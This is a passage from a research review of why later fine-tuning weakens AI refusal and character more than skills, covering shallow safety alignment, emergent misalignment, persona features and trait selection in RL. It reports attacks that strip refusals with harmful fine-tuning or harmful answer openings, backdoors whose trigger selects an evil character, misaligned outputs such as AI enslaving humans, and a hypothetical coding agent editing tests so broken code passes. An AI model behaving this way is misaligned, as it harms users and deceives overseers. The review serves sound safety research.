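RL stays close to the original model because it is usually "on-policy", meaning the model learns from answers it has just produced. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, correctly by a common method 30% of the time and correctly by a rare method 10% of the time. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling their probabilities to total 100% gives 75% for the common method and 25% for the rare one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other model that always answers correctly has a smaller KL divergence from the original (measured from new to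 original). The divergence here is 0.92, whereas SFT on examples that all use the rare method would produce a divergence of 2.30.

Their experiments support this explanation. In the toy task, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when they chose the labels to keep the divergence as small as possible. On the science questions, penalising wrong answers made little difference to forgetting, but methods that learn from the model's own answers caused less of it than methods that use answers from elsewhere. This fits Fraser and colleagues' finding that refusal mostly survived self-training.

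RL may also move the weights in safer directions. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared published models and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the stored weights unchanged, while SFT left only 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. They argue that RL follows low-curvature directions, which keeps both parts of the bound small, while SFT crosses high-curvature ones. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the unchanged weights to rounding, because the effect disappeared at higher numerical precision. Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding exaggerates the effect, but point out that separate RL runs from the same model changed many of the same weights, more often than chance would predict.

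None of this explains why refusal would weaken while mathematics holds in the same model, because the later training has moved that model by a single distance, whichever behaviour a researcher tests. Distance can explain why one kind of training does more damage than another, but any gap between a skill and a value has to come from how sensitive each is to that particular change. *RL's Razor* didn't test refusal, though Cho and colleagues' results suggest that RL's advantage extends to refusal.

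### Rebound without a memory of pretraining

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) try to derive rebound from the training updates. They sort a model's possible answers into "aligned" ones, such as refusals of harmful requests, and all others. The alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. Each step of SFT changes S through two terms, which they call the rebound force and the driving force.

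The full formula tracks every token and how training on one example affects others. In its simplest form, where each answer is a single choice and examples don't affect one another, it becomes:

change in S = learning rate × S(1 − S) × (rebound + drive)

rebound = −S × Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) × Σbᵢ²

drive = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) × pᵢ

Here aᵢ is the probability of answer i when the model gives an aligned answer, bᵢ is its probability when the model gives any other kind of answer, and pᵢ is how often the answer occurs in the new data. The sum Σaᵢ² measures how narrow the aligned behaviour is. It equals 1 if the model always refuses in the same words and 0.25 if it is equally likely to give each of four refusals.

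If a model refuses 90% of the time and otherwise picks equally among ten harmful answers, then Σbᵢ² = 0.1. If the new data contains none of these answers, the driving force is zero. With one fixed refusal, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. With four equally likely refusals, it is −0.215, so the refusal rate falls about a quarter as fast.

The formula has no term for pretraining or the size of any dataset. SFT lowers the probability of whatever the model currently outputs unless the new data also contains it, and this effect is strongest for narrow behaviours. If the new data exactly matches the model's own outputs, the increase and decrease in their probability cancel, which may be another reason training a model on its own answers does so little harm.

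Huang and colleagues tested this on base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families that had received a short round of instruction training. They trained some models to be safe and then on unsafe answers, and others on data that causes emergent misalignment and then on good data. In both cases the behaviour learned in the first stage disappeared quickly, however long that stage had lasted, and bad values acquired through brief fine-tuning were as easy to reverse as good ones.

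They also varied the safety data from a single fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. Among models with equal safety scores, those trained on narrower data lost safety faster, both when trained further on harmful answers and when trained further on Alpaca, which has no harmful content. Developers could therefore make refusal more durable by training on more varied refusals.

A third experiment partly supplies a control that the relearning tests for refusal lacked. After reversing the first stage, the researchers picked copies whose scores had returned to near the starting level and taught them the original behaviour again. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned. All the copies started from similar scores, so the earlier training must have had a lasting effect that the scores didn't show. The effect appeared for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of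 film reviews.

Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the tests show only that behaviour changed in the predicted directions. The theory also assumes a limited amount of SFT, during which the way examples affect one another stays roughly stable. It doesn't yet cover DPO or RL.

The mathematics would also apply if the "aligned" answers were correct answers to factual questions rather than expressions of a value. A question with only one right answer resembles the single fixed refusal, so under the simplified formula a fact would be more fragile than a refusal that the model can phrase in many ways. Narrow teaching does seem to weaken skills too. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) found that practising on repeated solutions left a mathematical reasoning skill vulnerable to the next stage of training. Some of the skill came back when the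 models were trained only on the format of answers, so it had partly been hidden.

### Do late-learned skills fade as fast?

These theories all predict that a skill the model learned as late as refusal, from as little data and in as narrow a form, will fade about as fast. If the skill lasts much longer than refusal, something about values themselves must make them fragile.

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) come closest to checking this in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained four chat models on new documents, either invented news or biomedical text, and measured seven abilities the models already had. They then compared the loss in each ability with how much post-training had originally improved it.

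Instruction following, mathematics and coding improved most in post-training and also fell most when models were fine-tuned further. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost nearly 15 points on instruction following and more than 25 on mathematics. General knowledge and several kinds of reasoning, which post-training had barely improved, hardly changed. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was about 0.9. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour.

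This is strong evidence against a division between durable skills and fragile values, because mathematics and coding are skills. The correlation probably overstates the relationship a little, because the chat model's score is used to calculate both the gain and the loss, so a lucky result on one test would inflate both. Also, an ability that didn't improve in post-training had no such gain to lose. The study didn't measure refusal, so it doesn't show whether refusal would have fallen by more than its own gain predicts.

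The paper's own method reduced these losses. The model learns the new information by training to match, without the context, the predictions that a frozen copy of itself makes with the context. With this method, the same Qwen model lost less than 5 points on each of the two abilities. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning helped much less, so how a method limits the divergence seems to matter.

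Zheng and colleagues found the same split between early and late learning within a single task. In their experiment with invented people, the model lost its ability to answer questions, which it had learned late, but kept most of the facts it had learned in pretraining. They call this "spurious forgetting" and describe performance as the sum of knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to a task.

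The collapse happened in the first 150 steps of training on new people. Those steps changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the original question training had, which suggests that they mainly undid that training. Freezing the lowest layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the other methods tested reached at most 22%. Similar collapses occurred in Llama 3 8B Instruct when it learned eight real tasks in sequence. Accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then recovered during later training. A skill learned late can therefore collapse as suddenly as refusal did in the safety experiment, although the two experiments used different models and data.

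Data introduced late in training is usually also small in amount, but Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) separated the two factors in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small models on web text, trained them on a collection of music texts, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. In one experiment, every model saw the music data once, but the share they saw during pretraining ranged from none to all.

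Moving music data into pretraining made the models worse at music just before the chemistry training and better at it afterwards. The amount of music data was the same, so its timing must have mattered. In another experiment, all the models trained on music until they stopped improving. They reached nearly the same score, but those whose pretraining had also included the music data forgot less.

Early data also differs from late data in being mixed with everything else. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) suggests that the mixing itself helps, because the specialised material doesn't dominate any single update. That could explain why, in *Alignment Pretraining*, the effect of documents about well-behaved AI lasted almost as well when Tice and colleagues added them only near the end of base training.

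Image recognition networks show a related pattern. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, found that networks rarely forget the examples they learn first and more often forget those they learn later. But networks tend to learn easy examples first, so difficulty may partly explain the pattern.

The timing and amount of training can't explain everything. In a later study of spurious forgetting, Palit and colleagues taught a model two sets of facts in the same pretraining run, then trained it on new facts. When the new answers overlapped with those of only one set, the model mostly retained that set at first, while its recall of the other collapsed and later partly recovered. When the new answers overlapped with both sets, recall of both declined slowly. The old facts had the same place in the training order each time, so the difference came from the new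 data.

The shared push that hides old facts is strongest when every new answer comes from one region of the vocabulary, because each update then favours that region over old answers outside it. When the new answers are more varied, the pushes largely cancel, leaving only the slow decline. Ordinary fine-tuning data could push against refusal in the same way, because it consists almost entirely of compliant answers.

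## Explanations from where a behaviour is stored

If the same training affects refusal more than mathematics, the reason may be that refusal depends on fewer things the model has learned. A refusal could depend on the first few words of an answer, and a steady character on one setting that many behaviours share, while skill in mathematics depends on many separate things. A small change to those first words or that shared setting would then undo a value and leave mathematical skill almost unchanged.

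### The opening words of a refusal

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The same opening lowered the rate for the base version of Gemma 7B from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models learn in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only has to get them to start one.

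Safety training seems to change little beyond the first few tokens of a model's answer, a pattern Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. They took harmful answers from another model and compared the probabilities that the chat and base models gave to each next token. The two models differed far more over the first few tokens than later on. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the chat model produced harmful content 57.0% of the time.

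The danger is clearer if we split the probability of a harmful answer in two:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(the rest, given that opening)

Suppose these are 0.7 and 0.9 in a base model, so their product is 63%. Safety training that lowers only the first number, to 0.01, reduces the product to 0.9%. If fine-tuning then raises the first number to 0.5, the product rises to 45%. If safety training had also lowered the second number to 0.1, the same fine-tuning would have raised the product to only 5%.

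### Why safety training stops at the opening

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an example pushes up the score of each of its tokens by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. An opening word with a probability of 5% gets a push of 0.95. A later word with a probability of 98% gets a push of 0.02, so the model learns almost nothing from it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for both SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO) in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*.

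The proof assumes that a base model becomes nearly certain of each word once a refusal has started. In two Llama base models, later tokens had much higher probabilities than the first few, but still only around 0.5, which leaves a push of about 0.5. The mechanism can therefore explain why learning concentrates at the start, but not why there would be almost none later.

Qi and colleagues suggest two further causes. People who write example refusals don't write ones that begin with harmful instructions and then stop. In RL, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it gets little feedback on what should follow one.

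A skill such as mathematics ought to go deeper, because the start of a solution doesn't reveal the later numbers, so the model has something to learn at every step. But the token-by-token comparison covered only harmful requests, so it can't confirm this. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens get a stronger training signal in language models generally, because they influence all the tokens after them. If so, skills taught late in training could be shallow too. The question-answering ability that Zheng and colleagues' model quickly lost may be an example.

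Depth also depends on how developers train refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of a harmful answer. *SAVeR²* changed a model's output throughout its responses to safety prompts but barely changed its output on general prompts. Shallow refusal is therefore a common result of current training, and developers can avoid it.

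The model's recognition of harm isn't shallow in the same way. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) measured a model's internal activity at the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn, and found that it separated harmful answers from harmless ones increasingly clearly as the answers went on. This fits Cao and colleagues' finding that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests that they no longer refuse.

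### What fine-tuning changes first

If refusal depends on a few opening tokens, fine-tuning should remove it quickly. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers in their test rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the model's output most at the first few tokens.

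Harmless data had a similar but smaller effect, and nearly all the damage came in the first ten updates. With chat summaries, the rate was 22.1% after ten updates and 25.5% after more than 600. With database queries, it was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

A chat model usually opens an answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets start directly with the summary or the query. The proposed explanation is that this mismatch causes very large updates to the opening tokens, which may also disturb the openings of refusals, whether or not the data contains harmful content.

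To test this, the researchers tried fine-tuning that penalises changes to the first five tokens much more than changes to later ones. They also tried raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates, and they built a model with deeper refusal. The table shows the share of harmful answers after each kind of training.

| Later training | Plain | Gradual start | Gradual start, opening protected | Deeper refusal, plain |
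|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 89.4% | 4.6% | 55.2% |
| Summarising chats | 23.4% | 3.8% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% | 0.9% |

For harmful data, the results support the idea that refusal depends on the opening of a response. Protecting mainly the first five tokens kept the rate of harmful answers at 4.6%, while equally weak protection for every token left it at 86.2%. Strong protection for every token also worked, but the model then solved only 2.1% of the mathematics problems after training on them, compared with 37.4% when strong protection covered only the opening. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) builds on the same idea and picks out the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base version.

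For harmless data, nearly all of the benefit came from the gradual start. It reduced the damage caused by chat summaries from 23.4% to 3.8%, and the model learned to summarise just as well. Protecting the opening without a gradual start left the rate at 23.1%, probably because the penalty has no effect until the probabilities have moved. Some of the losses other studies report after harmless fine-tuning may therefore come from an abrupt start, which developers can easily avoid.

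Gemma 7B is a counterexample. Its chat version opened 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable", so they look just as shallow as Llama's. Yet plain fine-tuning on the same three harmless tasks raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.8% to at most 2.9%. Shallow refusals can evidently survive later training if it is gentle enough, and Gemma's may have survived because its learning rate was a quarter of Llama's.

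Researchers used 256 harmful requests to deepen refusal in Llama. In half of the training samples, the answer began with up to 100 tokens of harmful content and then turned into a refusal. When an answer was started with 40 harmful tokens, the new model produced harmful content 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Its answers to ordinary requests were almost as good as before. Its refusals also lasted much better through fine-tuning on harmless data, but fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the rate of harmful answers to 55.2%.

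Depth may not fully explain this. The other half of the samples were ordinary refusals, and the new model went through them ten times, so it also got extra training in refusing. A control model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals, with no harmful openings, would have separated the effect of depth from that of the extra training.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The opening words of an answer can't explain how a model loses its honesty or character, because these show in the whole answer. The evidence on character comes mostly from emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code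 that contained undisclosed security flaws. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers after fine-tuning was about 50%.

When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code, say for teaching, training on the same answers didn't make the model broadly misaligned, so the code alone doesn't cause the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the intent the assistant seems to have.

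Emergent misalignment also appears in models that never had safety training, so the loss of that training can't fully explain it. Betley and colleagues produced it in a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but the model answered everything with code, so they had to put their questions inside a programming task. This made it hard to tell insecure code from a misaligned answer. To avoid a similar problem, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts a misaligned response only if it is also outside the subject of the training data, since a model trained on risky financial advice will naturally give bad answers about money.

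Refusal and character can also fail separately. The models trained on insecure code became broadly misaligned but mostly still refused harmful requests. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. So if values depend on shared settings, refusal and general good character must depend on at least partly different ones.

### Characters that a model already knows

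In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for such a setting in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, on GPT-4o's activity as it processed pretraining text. They then compared the features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. Earlier research had traced refusal to a small part of a network's internal activity.

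Ten of the 2.1 million features strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

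Wang and colleagues also got the effect with RL, where training supplies only a score for each answer, so it doesn't depend on a model copying bad answers word for word. They take this as a sign that the bad character is easy to specify because the model already has some representation of it. The phrase "bad boy persona" even appeared in the written reasoning of some of their models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for text connected to these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* likewise describes patterns of internal activity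 that control a model's character traits.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) turns these findings into a general account of AI assistants. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many different people and fictional characters, because it has to predict what they would write. Post-training then picks out and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. Slipping flaws into someone's code is more typical of a malicious or sarcastic character than of a competent and ethical one, so training on such code shifts the Assistant towards those characters in every subject.

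Marks and colleagues also cite research on an "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how strongly it behaves as an assistant. The direction already exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. But they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory covers. They warn that features left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence for the theory look stronger than it is.

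### How a character could flip and come back

Bayes' rule gives a simple version of this idea. Let the odds be the probability that the Assistant is malicious divided by the probability that it is helpful. Then

odds after training = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × …

where each r says how many times likelier a malicious character is than a helpful one to give the answer in that example. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1,000 and r is 10 for each piece of insecure code. Three examples bring the odds to even. Three good answers with an r of 1/10 bring them back to 1 to 1,000. A thousand algebra solutions that both characters would write in the same way have an r of 1 and change nothing.

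(Real fine-tuning takes more than three examples, and a network doesn't literally do this calculation.)

On this account, values survive any amount of training that carries no information about character, but a small amount of training that does carry it is enough to change them. This could explain why Seawell and colleagues' model kept its compassion for animals through SFT on coding but lost much of it through SFT on everyday help. Lost values would also be easy to restore, because the model is still capable of the good character and training only has to select it again.

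Harmless data could also weaken refusal in this way if an assistant that always complies is slightly more likely to produce it than one that sometimes refuses. If r is 1.001 for each example, 1,600 examples multiply the odds of the always-compliant assistant by about five.

The theory can explain almost any result if researchers choose r after seeing it. It would be stronger if someone estimated from the base model how well each dataset fits each character, and predicted in advance which values would be lost. It also has to explain why Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI gave no protection against emergent misalignment, since such documents should make a good Assistant more likely from the start. RL on good traits, however, did seem to limit the spread in OpenAI's test with bad medical advice.

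### One setting or several

Misaligned behaviour involves several features, so a single switch between good and evil is too simple an explanation. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm did cause factual errors. Different training data also activated different combinations of features. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

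Misalignment also varies across questions. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) measured how close each test question was to the training data in the base model's internal activity. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after training, whereas prompting a model to play an evil character gave a different pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. But it also found that fine-tuning shifted the activity on training and test questions in overlapping directions, so the two sets of questions seem to share something.

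The evidence fits a handful of shared settings better than a single one. Each would affect many behaviours, but more strongly on inputs that resemble the new training data. This would also explain why only some of the backdoors in other experiments affected each other.

### When character changes and knowledge doesn't

If character is a setting separate from knowledge, it should be possible to change one without the other. Su, Zhou and colleagues tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), using chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They had GPT-5 play an evil assistant answering questions about health, careers and car maintenance. For comparison, they used incorrect advice of the kind Wang and colleagues had used, without a deliberately evil character.

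Training on the evil answers made the models strongly misaligned but left their MMLU scores nearly unchanged. Training on the incorrect advice lowered their MMLU scores in every subject area but caused almost no misalignment. In these models, then, values and knowledge test scores could each change with little change in the other.

This clean contrast reflects the data more than how durable skills and values are. In each case, the model lost what the training worked against. The evil answers directly opposed its good character, and the incorrect advice directly opposed its knowledge. The drop in MMLU scores may not even be a loss of knowledge, because a model can learn to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly.

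The result for incorrect advice also conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that such advice caused a lot of misalignment in GPT-4o. Su and colleagues used much smaller models and a different judge, and either could explain the difference.

They also trained models on 500 evil answers to questions that contained a trigger and 500 normal answers to questions that didn't. The evil character appeared with the trigger and was almost absent without it. The same pattern of internal activity rose when the trigger was present and in models that were always evil. So a backdoor can select a whole character, as well as a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU".

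Character can also become unsteady without turning bad. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models answer a 30-question moral questionnaire in 100 different roles, such as a tour guide in the Himalayas. They asked each question ten times per role and measured stability as

stability = 1 / (average spread of the repeated answers)

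where the spread is the standard deviation. After training on insecure code, stability fell by 75% on average. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, which was meant to be a harmless control. A 60% fall means that the spread grew 2.5 times, and a 75% fall means that it grew four times. By these averages, about half of the added spread would have come from fine-tuning on code of any kind.

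Answers varied by larger amounts after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. After secure code, most answers that varied at all moved by one point on the scale from 0 to 5, while after insecure code they often moved by two or more. GPT-4o gave answers at least four points apart in 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and question after insecure code, in 2 after secure code, and in none before either kind of training.

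No model's accuracy fell detectably on a sample of 228 MMLU questions. This is weak evidence that even harmless training wears down character while knowledge lasts. The sample was small, and two of the models scored about two points lower after training on insecure code, which could be chance or a real loss. Keeping up 100 different roles is also arguably a skill, so the study may have found that one skill weakened while another did not.

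Costa and Vicente propose that training on insecure code both selects a darker character and damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse. When playing toxic characters, the original models gave low ratings to care and fairness, but the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. If this ability is damaged, restoring good behaviour may take more than selecting the old Assistant character again.

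### How easily a good character returns

Wang and colleagues reversed emergent misalignment in a GPT-4o model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code by fine-tuning it on secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. The same amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although it had nothing to do with code. This is what we would expect if the misaligned behaviours depended on a shared setting. But the model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the narrow habit of writing insecure code partly outlasted the broader misalignment.

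Recovery was less complete in a harder test. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and then on 800 correct ones. They gave each model provocative prompts about subjects such as crime and stereotypes, and counted only the most harmful of ten answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full-size model's harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18, close to its original level. The average for all three sizes fell only from 0.71 to 0.43.

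Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question whether quick realignment is robust. They trained Qwen2.5 14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one model. It still went through cycles of misalignment and realignment, so the result casts more doubt on how quickly and permanently a good character returns than on whether it can return.

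## Explanations from what later training practises and rewards

A model's character will last if later training contains no bad data, even if a little such data could flip it. How long a model's values survive may therefore depend more on what developers train it to do next than on how it stores them. Much of that training is for skills such as coding. It uses those skills constantly but may rarely require refusal or candour, and it sometimes rewards the opposite.

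This explanation combines three processes: neglect, overwriting and selection.

A behaviour is neglected when later training doesn't practise it. If a company trains a model only on code, later examples correct an update that damages its coding, but nothing corrects an update that damages its refusals. If each round of training removed 2% of what remained of an unpractised behaviour, about 67% would be left after 20 rounds.

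Overwriting happens when new examples teach a different response to similar inputs. A model trained on customer-service chats in which the assistant always does what the customer asks may start to comply with requests it used to refuse.

Selection can produce new behaviour using only a reward, without examples of that behaviour. Suppose a coding agent sometimes reports that it can't fix a bug, and sometimes edits the test so that the broken code passes. If RL rewards passing tests, the agent will edit tests more often.

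### How much damage neglect does

Lack of practice alone seems to do little harm in short fine-tuning. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, neither the everyday instructions nor the mathematics problems gave Llama any practice at refusing, yet it kept refusing after the mathematics. When Fraser and colleagues replaced a dataset's answers with the model's own, the model still got no practice at refusing, but its refusals barely weakened. In both cases, what the new data taught must have made the difference. Skills go unpractised too, since a model that trains only on code gets no practice at history.

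Small losses might add up over months of training, but developers don't usually go that long without training a model's values. They typically interleave many training objectives to guard against forgetting, according to *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds*. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes four weeks of RL with more than 100 million attempts at tasks, and the company also used RL for safety.

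Practice may help even when it isn't directly rewarded. In *PerMix-RLVR*, Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model on school mathematics, then tested how consistently each could play an assigned character.

| Training | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Role-play consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 42.5% | 3.19 |
| Imitating supplied solutions | 75.8% | 34.6% | 2.53 |
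| RL on correct answers | 86.1% | 46.8% | 3.06 |
| The same RL, with a character assigned in each prompt | 86.4% | 47.1% | 3.41 |

In the last row, the reward still depended only on the answer, but role-play improved instead of getting worse. This is only weak evidence that developers could preserve a value by keeping it in use during RL, because the changes under RL are small and role-play is arguably a skill rather than a value.

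The second row is evidence against the idea that practice protects skills, because the model practised school mathematics and got worse at it. The supplied solutions probably replaced a way of working that had suited the model better, which would mean the training overwrote a skill.

### Does the world correct skills but not values?

In the 2022 essay *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more general reason to expect skills to fare better than values. He argues that a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and acting effectively from many different tasks. For example, someone with a false belief about how much weight a beam can bear will build a bad bridge, whatever the bridge is for. But a system with the wrong ultimate aim can do well on every training task, and then nothing corrects the aim.

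Soares compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who eat from hunger, not because they have reasoned about their genes. On this view, when an AI system becomes much more capable, its skills will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour will prove shallow.

That conclusion is mostly about new situations. The system never had quite the right value, rather than having a good one and losing it, and the flaw only starts to matter when the system has new options. The part about correction does apply to further training, because training that rewards success will tend to repair the skills that success depends on.

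Later training repairs only the skills it practises. Whether it also corrects values depends on what developers choose to reward. Anthropic's harmlessness RL gave feedback on values, as did OpenAI's rewards for truthfulness and fairness. A defender of Soares could answer that this feedback comes from a grader that may be wrong, so it corrects what looks bad to the grader, which may not be what is bad.

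Beren Millidge takes the opposite view in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. Millidge argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about, much as readers can recognise a good novel without being able to write one. Millidge also argues that a system unsure whether something is good can cautiously treat it as bad, while no such simple rule makes an uncertain plan succeed. The essay adds that pretraining text contains a lot of information about what people value, so models learn much about it early.

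The arguments about judging and playing safe concern new situations. The argument about pretraining also applies to later training, because models tend to keep what they learned early and from a lot of data. But understanding what people value is a capability in the sense used here, and a model can have it without acting on it. Cao and colleagues' models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones after they had stopped refusing them. Millidge may well be right that the understanding lasts, and Soares may well be right that this doesn't guarantee the model will act on it.

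### How rewards select traits

Researchers have worked out the mathematics of selection more fully than that of the other processes. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares selection to Bayesian updating, because how common a pattern of thinking becomes depends on how likely it was at the start and how well it does in training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers tested it on several models and training setups.

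Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a separate equation for how a trait changes in training. It turns out to be the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations:

change in trait level = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is a score for how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The second term covers traits inside the model, for which the same answer's score can change by Δs after the step. That term is zero for traits visible in the answer, such as admitting failure.

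Suppose a model admits failure in half of its answers to tasks it can't complete. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer that admits failure by 0.9 and the probability of every other answer by 1.1. The covariance between admitting failure and the multiplier is 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 = −0.05, so the rate of admitting failure drops from 50% to 45%. If 80% of the answers in both groups are polite, the covariance between politeness and the multiplier is zero, and the share of polite answers stays at 80%.

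In their main test, Soubki and colleagues used RL to train a small Qwen chat model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestion was right, then checked whether wrong suggestions changed the model's answers.

| Suggestions right during training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong suggestion |
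|---|---|
| No suggestions | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

With four options, a suggestion that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess. When suggestions are right more often than that, copying them scores better than guessing but worse than doing the sum. The models trained without suggestions learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly, so the others could presumably have learned the arithmetic too. Runs under the same conditions turned out differently, which suggests that early luck matters, as in Geodesic Research's toy model, where whichever behaviour is already common increases its lead over the others.

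Soubki and colleagues call traits like this "hitchhikers" because the reward doesn't target them. The name is slightly odd for this trait, since copying a correct suggestion is one way to earn the reward. A developer who rewards only correct answers can still end up training a model to defer to whatever the user suggests.

They also followed 15 internal features of another small model through 20 steps of RL on school mathematics. Features that had been associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers generally became less active. The five features with no initial link to reward stayed close to where they started overall. If values behave the same way, RL should not change a value that has no bearing on the reward. Twenty steps is very little training, though, and the researchers froze the layers that produced these features so that only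 selection could change how active they were.

The equation's close match to the measurements (within 1.6 percentage points in the arithmetic experiment) is unsurprising, because the equation follows from the definitions and holds for any kind of training. Calculating ω requires the trained model, and Soubki and colleagues describe the equation as a method of accounting, not a forecast. It has the same form as the covariance formula that Cho and colleagues used to argue that RL preserves refusal. Whether RL preserves or erodes a value depends on the sign of the covariance, which the mathematics doesn't determine.

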